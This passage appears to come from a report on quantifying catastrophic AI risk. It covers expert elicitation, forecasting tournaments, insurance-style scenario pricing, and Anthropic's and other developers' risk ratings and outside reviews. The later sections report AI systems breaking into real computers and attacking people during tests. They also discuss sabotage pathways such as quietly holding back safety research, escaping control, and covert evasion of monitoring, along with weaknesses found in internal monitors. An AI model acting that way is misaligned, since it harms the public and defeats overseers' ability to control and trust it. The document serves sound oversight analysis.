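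A second argument can lower the total. Suppose another team reaches one in a million by a different method, and its model also has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both models are flawed only 1 time in 10,000, and the total drops to about 1 in 90,000. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models partly for this reason. But if both teams rely on the same benchmarks and consult the same few experts, one mistake could easily affect both models, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

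## Can experts supply the missing probabilities?

An analyst who breaks a risk into steps still needs a probability for each unmeasured step, and usually gets it by asking experts. Moody's did this when it guessed its default correlations, and so did Murray and colleagues for their ransomware example. In expert elicitation, the formal version of this practice, the analyst fixes the questions in advance, asks for probabilities instead of general opinions, and documents the answers so others can check them.

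### From separate answers to one number

The questions put to experts need definite answers, even if nobody will ever collect them. Whether AI "helps terrorists" is too vague. It is clear enough to ask how many of 100 untrained people would finish a given laboratory procedure in eight weeks with a given AI system, because someone could in principle run the trial. Each expert answers alone and explains the answer. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes the Delphi method, in which the analyst then shares all the answers and reasons with the group and lets everyone revise over several rounds. If the experts still disagree after that, the analyst combines their answers mathematically.

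The choice of formula matters most when experts disagree widely. If five experts put the yearly chance of some harm at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the median is 1% and the average is 7.3%. Most of the average comes from the 30% estimate, but raising that estimate to 90% wouldn't change the median. A developer who thinks any of the five could be right should probably use the average, while one who suspects that the 30% was a careless answer would prefer the median.

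Ranges are even easier to combine badly. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert who is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a confident range of 5 to 6, which both experts think is unlikely to contain the quantity. Averaging the two probability distributions keeps about half the probability near each expert's range.

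### Weighting experts by a test

In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way of testing experts before relying on them. Each expert answers the questions under study and some calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the expert does not. For every question the expert gives a median, a low figure with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, and a high figure with a 5% chance that the truth is above it.

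Those three figures divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If there are N calibration questions, and a share s of the true values falls in a band that should contain a share p, the mismatch is

2N × [sum over the four bands of s × ln(s / p)]

The expert's accuracy score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large through bad luck. With ten questions, an expert whose bands contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values scores 0.83. A badly overconfident expert whose bands contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores 0.0018, because six true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only one.

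Anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke's method also scores precision, and the analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Precision usually varies by a factor of about three within a panel, while accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy. If the overconfident expert above is three times as precise as the other, the overconfident expert gets 0.6% of the weight and the other gets 99.4%. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

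Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage that invasive species arriving by ship did to the American Great Lakes. Nobody could observe the lakes without the invaders, so nine experts estimated what fish catches and other figures would have been. They also answered 13 calibration questions about real figures that the government had not yet published. Their accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. Weighting all nine experts equally gave a combined score of 0.044, while Cooke's method, which used only two of them, scored 0.928. Both approaches gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

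The 0.928 is inflated because the researchers set the weights with the same 13 questions they used to score the result. The same problem affects the result that Colson and Cooke report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, where Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies. For a fairer test, Cooke and colleagues set the weights with 80% of each study's calibration questions and scored the combined answers on the rest. Cooke's weights did better in 42 of 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur about once in five million tries. The weighted answers were slightly less accurate on average than the equally weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54), but they were precise enough to make up for it.

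About three-quarters of the 530 experts in those studies had accuracy scores below 0.05, a common threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Reputation is a poor substitute for testing experts. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication records but not performance.

These tests show that the weights carry over from some calibration questions to others in the same field, but they can't show the same for the question the analyst cares about, which usually never gets an answer. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, seven of the 20 experts each went from having no weight to having all of it, depending on which calibration questions the researchers used.

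For frontier AI, Cooke's method suits single steps better than whole catastrophes. For example, before experts estimate how many novices would succeed in a laboratory with a new AI system, they could predict the results of finished but unpublished trials. Colson and Cooke say the ideal target is a quantity people could measure in theory but not in practice, such as a new substance's toxicity in humans. They warn that outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour may be impossible to predict. Much of AI risk depends on behaviour, including how many people will attempt an attack and how governments will respond.

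### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters to estimate the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. Participants made individual forecasts, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their estimates. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. It couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, so for distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the others will forecast.

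The table shows median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. The AI rows use only the AI experts' estimates.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
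| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so their answers may partly reflect a general view of how dangerous the world is.

Four months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the two sides, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The format probably wasn't the main obstacle, though some participants blamed its long comment threads, slow replies and dozens of questions. The institute later ran a smaller project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI looked together for near-term events that would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an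 existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and again neither side changed its view much.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when decades will pass before a wrong forecast could embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were. This explanation is plausible, but people who think the danger will come from AI systems much more capable than those of the next few years would also make extreme long-run forecasts.

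The medians depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. A commenter on the institute's announcement points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

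Estimates may also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples. An employee of the institute guessed that wording affected the tournament's participants less than the public, but even a much smaller effect could be as large as the gap between the two groups.

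### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They included questions on four AI benchmarks, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
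| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million.

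The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat members of the public but did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecaster, but it did not beat the trend formula either.

The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any long-run risk, so short-run accuracy gives little reason to trust one long-run estimate over another.

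The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks are a modest reason to prefer their judgment about AI. The same surge of progress decided all four benchmark questions, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without that assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of it seems to come from what each group expects such systems to do rather than how soon it expects them to arrive.

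### Does forecasting skill carry over?

Superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. These questions often have a base rate, such as how often a sitting president wins re-election, and the quick results let forecasters learn from their mistakes. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no base rate to start from and no quick results to learn from.

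The probabilities are also much smaller. Someone who can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance may be unable to tell 0.4% from 3%, and their score on ordinary questions would hardly show it. Even humanity's survival to 2100 would barely help us choose between the two groups' estimates of extinction from AI. It should shift the odds between them by less than 3%, because both groups thought survival very likely.

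*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-wrote, calls ordinary forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful forecasts of existential risk. It proposes scoring what can be scored now, above all how well people predict each other's judgments. Someone who can predict the other side's forecasts presumably understands its arguments. Some evidence suggests that people who are good at this also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody yet knows whether that holds for forecasts that span decades.

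In the tournament, the participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. That would favour the sceptics if this skill went with long-range accuracy. But the superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. Reciprocal scoring also can't detect an error that most participants share.

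A more modest defence is that nobody else has a track record on such questions either, and that published medians let people say where they disagree and by how much. Karger and colleagues accept that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events. When more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, researchers will at least be able to check whether accuracy over two or three years predicts accuracy over eight.

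### Writing disasters and pricing them

A forecaster can answer only the questions that someone has thought to ask. Carpenter and colleagues therefore propose "dark speculation", an organised process of searching for new disaster scenarios and estimating the risk of each.

They build on an exercise that American insurers already do. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers must estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb goes off in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium-137. The instructions specify the street corner, the amount of explosive, the wind and the contaminated area. Insurers report what they would probably pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The exercise is mainly for estimating losses, so it doesn't provide the probability of an attack.

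In a method called dark speculation, one group writes a scenario of an AI disaster that specifies who does what at each stage. A second group, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. An agency adds their figures to a running total, publishes the scenario and orders another.

Carpenter and colleagues sort events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. Each new scenario moves an event from unimagined to imagined, and a real disaster moves one to observed. They represent losses with a compound Poisson process, a standard tool in insurance:

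X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here X(t) is the total loss by time t, N(t) is the number of disasters by then, and each Z is the loss from one disaster. Disasters occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, and a recent disaster doesn't change the chance of another. If the average loss per disaster is ξ, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. Their estimator, the "process-knowable risk estimate", calculates λ × ξ separately for observed and imagined events and adds the two results.

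For example, suppose an AI failure causes a $50 million loss once every five years, or $10 million a year on average. Underwriters imagine two worse disasters, and estimate that one would cause a $20 billion loss once in 1,000 years and the other a $500 billion loss once in 10,000 years. These add $20 million and $50 million a year, bringing the expected loss to $80 million a year. An analyst who uses only the historical record would estimate $10 million, and one who informally accounts for a fifth of the imagined risk would estimate $24 million. Carpenter and colleagues prove that ignoring imagined events makes an analyst underestimate both the expected loss and how much losses could vary.

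However, they measure those shortfalls against the underwriters' own figures, and their main comparison assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero. If the $20 billion disaster should have been rated once in 10,000 years instead of once in 1,000, it adds $2 million a year, not $20 million. Underwriters normally learn from claims, but these disasters have produced none.

Detailed scenarios create another problem. A bombing on a particular street corner on a particular morning has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters have to choose a wider reference class of similar attacks and price that. If the reference classes for two scenarios overlap, adding their figures counts some of the risk twice.

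Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and the underwriters apart because a writer's job is to make a disaster coherent and vivid, which can make it seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who didn't help write the scenario are freer to call it nearly impossible. This works if they become more sceptical as the scenarios become more extreme. If they are as frightened as the writers, one lurid scenario could push the total past the level at which a regulator would ban or delay an AI system. This risk is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute the scenario's effect.

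Scenarios can be useful even if nobody trusts the risk estimates attached to them. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent for an attack on the New York subway. Going through the attack stage by stage shows where someone could stop it, for instance by monitoring for the original request to the AI system and alerting the security services.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness, and writers may keep producing variations on familiar stories. A misaligned AI system might avoid the harms people have described and choose one they haven't, so some scenarios may have to stay secret. Unimagined events remain outside the estimate, and an agency with hundreds of priced scenarios could easily forget them.

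Nobody has reported a trial of the full process for AI. Insurers do answer the terrorism scenarios, but no attack like the one in Atlanta has ever tested their loss estimates. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it. Cybercrime would be an easy place to start, because new kinds of attack appear often enough to check how many of them the writers had foreseen.

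### AI systems in place of experts

Good experts are scarce and elicitation takes a lot of their time, so some researchers, including Murray and colleagues, have begun to use AI systems instead. Carpenter and colleagues suggest having AI systems write scenarios but report no results. Touzet and colleagues still list "scalable, calibrated expert judgment" among the methods that AI risk modelling needs to develop.

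There is little measured evidence that simulated experts can replace human experts in estimating risk. Murray and colleagues' simulated experts sometimes expected much smaller increases in losses than the human experts did, so an analyst can't treat the two groups as interchangeable. The comparison doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

Cooke's calibration questions could help settle that, since an AI system can give a median and a range just as a person can. The answers would have to become known after the system's training, or it might reproduce them from its training data. A good score would support using the system for similar questions, but as with human experts, its accuracy might not extend to events with no precedent.

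Having one AI system play many experts adds less than it seems to, because the simulated experts' errors can be correlated. By the same arithmetic as Moody's diversity score, if the errors in ten simulated answers have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging them reduces error about as much as averaging 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or 1.6, independent answers. With the same correlation, a thousand simulated answers are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones.

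## How do AI developers rate these risks now, and who checks them?

AI developers use test results, capability trends and expert judgment, but they rarely combine them into a published probability of catastrophe. Anthropic rates each kind of catastrophic risk in words such as "very low" and publishes its reasoning. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly ask whether a system has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies largely decide which outsiders can check their work and what those outsiders can see.

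### Anthropic's ratings from October 2025 to August 2026

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether any system Anthropic had released by summer 2025 might act on its own, against the company's intentions, and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They rated that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Two of their colleagues reviewed the work, as did METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack.

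In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risk, and began publishing regular risk reports. The *Risk Report* (2026) from that month covers all of Anthropic's systems, including those only its staff use.

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI system sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
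| AI automates research and technology advances dangerously fast | Very low |
| Someone uses AI to make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Someone uses AI to make a new and far deadlier kind | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's next full report, the *Risk Report* (2026) of August 14, covers the systems that existed on July 15, including "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

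In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the new name for the sabotage category, from "very low" to "low". It cited four recent cybersecurity incidents, which its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. In three, Claude systems broke into real computers during hacking tests because a mistake in another company's test environment had left the systems connected to the internet. In the fourth, Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test.

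Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi objects that the company found its own three incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old test records. The objection is serious because the low rating depends heavily on Anthropic noticing when its systems misbehave.

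Anthropic was also less confident about automated research. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company's best tests had become too easy to measure further progress. In a newer test, CoBench, AI systems try to find the causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a system that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Comparing scores with that figure gives a measure of how far a model is from a danger point, though the 85% is a judgment.

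Anthropic raised its February risk rating for known kinds of weapons from "very low" to "low" because it found a mistake. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. The number of exchanges doesn't show how many contractors, if any, asked for dangerous help. Anthropic could correct the rating by checking whether a safeguard was switched on, without anyone having to make a weapon. An outside reviewer with enough access could have made the same check in February.

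### A formula filled in with words

For misalignment, Anthropic starts with a formula for the expected catastrophic harm that its precautions would fail to prevent:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

Covered risk is harm from accidental misalignment through one of eight listed pathways. These range from quietly holding back on safety research to escaping the company's control. Uncovered risk is harm through any other pathway. Engineered risk is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system created on purpose.

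Anthropic divides the covered risk again, according to whether it already knows about the misalignment and whether the misalignment is "pervasive", appearing across many situations, or "context-dependent", appearing only in some. Each part is a product of three factors:

chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of that harm nobody prevents

An analyst could put numbers into this formula, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks. Anthropic uses words.

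| Misalignment | Chance and harm | Will precautions prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist; harm not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

As thezvi points out, the formula is true by definition, so it can't show that the risk is small, but it helps critics say exactly where they disagree. For example, thezvi doubts the "somewhat likely" in the second row. If a system were misaligned in many situations and nobody had noticed, Anthropic's monitoring would already have failed, so there would be little reason to expect it to prevent the harm.

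Errors that would be obvious in numbers are also easy to miss in words. Anthropic rates engineered risk "low", but wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" overall. If both ratings use the same scale, they are inconsistent, because the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

Anthropic's case that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four arguments. It has not seen such misalignment in earlier systems. Its experiments with deliberately misaligned systems suggest that it would notice the problem. The training it used probably would not produce it. Its alignment tests did not find any. Anthropic says each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but four independent arguments could together support a stronger conclusion.

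However, these arguments are not fully independent. Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if its systems had strong "covert capabilities", meaning they could deliberately evade the company's oversight. Suppose each argument would miss a severely misaligned system 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all four arguments would miss it 0.8% of the time. But if one in ten such systems could hide from all four, and the misses were independent for the rest, that figure would rise to about 11%. Anthropic's listed limitations include the possibility that its systems have stronger covert capabilities, or more awareness of being tested, than it expects.

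Uncovered risk is the risk from pathways that are not on a developer's list. Anthropic rates it low, largely because it searched for pathways beyond the eight on its list and believes those eight are sufficient. In reply, thezvi argues that a company will naturally have prepared for the dangers it listed, so its success with those eight is a poor guide to how it would handle a ninth.

Some of the factors could be measured. Anthropic uses older Claude systems to monitor how newer ones behave inside the company. A second stage of filtering reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Those results could be used directly to estimate the share of harm that nobody prevents, though they would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that Anthropic had thought to test.

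### What does "low" mean as a number?

Anthropic gives no strict definition of "very low" or "low", as thezvi notes, but other fields have defined similar phrases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a probability of 0 to 10%, while American intelligence analysts use it for 5 to 20%. American aviation regulators use "extremely improbable" for a failure expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

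The formula's result depends heavily on what "very unlikely" means. If it means 5%, and precautions prevent 60% of the harm, the expected harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is 5% × 40%, or 2% of the harm it would do without precautions. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 10,000, the result is 0.004%, which is 500 times smaller. Both readings fit Anthropic's words, but few people would call an expected harm equal to 2% of a global catastrophe "very low".

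Even careful readers have trouble distinguishing "very low" from "low". In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, and METR (2025) wrote that it agreed the risk was "low". In February 2026, Anthropic rated three of the four risks "very low" in a table, then wrote underneath that all four were "low". The blog post on the August report describes automated research as staying at "low", although the February table had put it at "very low".

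In the February report, Anthropic looked for kinds of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that likelihood were 1% to begin with, such sabotage would raise it to at least 1.5%, and if it were 10%, to at least 15%. The footnote with this figure gives no starting likelihood, so readers can compare sabotage with other catastrophic risks but can't tell how large any of them is.

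On automated research, Anthropic says in the August report that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". This is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but a weaker reason to publish a single word, which also hides the disagreement. A range such as "1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100", with the lowest and highest estimates explained, would show how little the company's experts agree. It would also fit Anthropic's (2026) description of the Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk".

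A rating in words avoids the false precision of Moody's limit of 0.0016%. Anthropic's "low, with substantial uncertainty" is better than an Aaa rating alone because it describes the evidence as well as the risk.

In February Anthropic also tied some of its terms for likelihood to conditions that anyone inside the company could check. It would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if AI systems could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed their output. It would consider sabotage "highly plausible" if AI systems routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. thezvi infers from the August report that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews, which would be a step towards the more dangerous case.

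### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. A system reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm substantially easier, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A group of senior staff advises the company's leaders on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework specifies how bad a harm must be more precisely than Anthropic's reports do, but it sets no limit on how likely that harm may be.

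OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 refers to estimating both severity and probability, which is closer to the usual definition of risk than a capability threshold is.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a system without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets its tests to raise an alert before a system reaches a level. The right margin for error depends on how fast capabilities will grow, which even expert testers can badly misjudge, as GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's network shows.

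The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for estimates of the probability and severity of each major risk. These estimates can be scores, matrices or probability distributions, in numbers or words, so a label such as "moderate" can be enough.

| Approach | What the developer judges | Form of the result |
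|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Expected harm after precautions | Words |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability, then whether safeguards are sufficient | High or Critical, then a decision |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability, then whether safeguards are sufficient | Level reached or not, then a decision |
| EU Code of Practice | Probability and severity | Numbers or words |

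Thresholds are easier to check than words such as "low", because two evaluators can run the same test and compare the results. But they can still disagree about whether a system has crossed a threshold. Anthropic sets its threshold for automated research at the point where AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. In April 2026 the company had to clarify that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. In August it judged that AI was speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of two.

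METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's systems had already crossed that threshold by July 15, but agrees that the catastrophic risk was low. These judgments are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning. However, the "low" rating alone doesn't show that METR and Anthropic disagreed about the measurement on which the warning depends.

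### A correct rating with too little evidence

METR's most critical published review of Anthropic's reports concerns the section on automated research in the February report. The section relied partly on a survey of people who used Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected to the small sample, the wording of the questions and the limited choice of answers, and noted that it had found such surveys hard to calibrate in its earlier research. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

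The miscount probably mattered less than the small sample. If 16 people had answered and all had said that the system could not replace a researcher, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar staff who would disagree would be 17%. With 15 answers, the limit would be 18%. Even with a correct count, a survey this small could miss considerable disagreement, and colleagues who use the same system in the same way could all make the same mistake.

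METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Evidence that a system can't replace a whole research team therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration.

METR concluded that it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the system had automated a major field of research. METR therefore thought the rating was right but inadequately supported, which a bank validator would call a failure of conceptual soundness. This weakness matters most for the next system, which Anthropic has to rate before months of public use can provide the missing evidence.

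Anthropic planned changes to the public report in response. METR took those changes into account in an updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had also revised an earlier document, a sabotage report on Opus 4.6, during review. METR (2026) received one version in February and another in March, and published its assessments of both. METR keeps its original reviews public, so readers can see what Anthropic had argued before anyone objected.

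In February, Anthropic warned that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In April it changed its policy on outside reviews. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, may now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has rules for the selection of reviewers, the timing of reviews, reviewers' access, and what a review contains.

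The Trust did not request a review of the August report before publication, and thezvi thinks it should request one next time. METR reviewed two sections anyway, but published its reviews in October and November, after the company had announced its ratings. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits the reports with making the company more transparent, but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

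### Who selects, pays and gives access

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers changed quickly during 2026. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms than the other two METR teams in the table.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August misalignment section | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or remove any part |
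| Review of the August automated research section | A private version and extensive other data | Could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| Team inside the company from October | About as much as an employee | No veto |

Anthropic removed nothing from the misalignment review, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but it is weak evidence of how companies use vetoes in general, because the public might never learn of a review that a company had blocked. The published criticism of the February report is better evidence that METR can disagree openly.

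*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team inside the company has six members. They may find things that no outsider could find by reading a report. For example, a METR staff member tried to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new weaknesses. Anthropic considered them all less severe than the ones it already knew about.

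Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a nonprofit, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. It still needs companies to grant it access, and a developer that disliked its findings could offer less next time, much as a bank could take its next CDO to another rating agency.

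Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Claude systems and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture, but would prefer the money to come from a shared pool or governments.

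Accenture has annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so losing one client would not threaten it. But the unit that does the evaluations might depend on this contract far more than the whole firm does. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology, whoever pays for the evaluations.

Even with better funding, evaluators would lack agreed standards. Anthropic acknowledges that none exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about both the science of evaluation and the field's independence. An evaluator with no conflict of interest can still run a test that the system recognises as a test, or fail to imagine the relevant harm.

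The EU code asks developers to use qualified independent evaluators but allows exceptions, for instance if a developer searches for them and finds none. In the United States, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Under both arrangements, developers can still choose their own evaluators.

Reviewers also need employees who can speak to them freely. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking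 out".

The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict sensitive information, including details that would help attackers, and employees can break such rules with good intentions. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who was right. If they are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, they are safest saying less, and an outside critic can't provide effective challenge on a problem they haven't heard about.

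### How far the comparison with rating agencies goes

Developers choose their reviewers and sometimes pay them, as issuers of mortgage securities did with rating agencies. A favourable review is commercially valuable to the developer, and a reviewer who loses access also loses influence and information. Only a few companies build frontier AI, so each has considerable leverage over reviewers. METR reduces its dependence on any one company by working with several. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

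Anthropic also uses its own earlier judgments as evidence, as Moody's did when it rated CDOs. It cites the apparent good behaviour of earlier Claude systems as a reason to trust new ones, and uses Claude systems as monitors. If it misjudged an earlier system, the same mistake could affect several parts of its case. The evidence still has some value because related systems probably do behave alike, but reviewers should not count each part as a separate confirmation.

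The biggest difference from credit ratings is that AI developers rate themselves. METR reviews Anthropic's rating but doesn't issue the official one, so Anthropic is more like a bank that grades its own bonds and invites a critic to comment. The conflict of interest is more direct than it was at Moody's, but it is also easier to see because Anthropic is openly rating its own model.

Anthropic has also disclosed more than the rating agencies usually did. It published a long argument, admitted that its weapons filters had been off and lowered its confidence in an earlier rating. Moody's, by contrast, kept its looser Aaa target unpublished and let CPDO ratings stand after finding its programming error. There is no public evidence so far that METR has softened a conclusion to keep its access. It criticised the February report, and Anthropic gave it more access later in the year. This record is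 encouraging, but it covers one reviewer and one company over less than a year.

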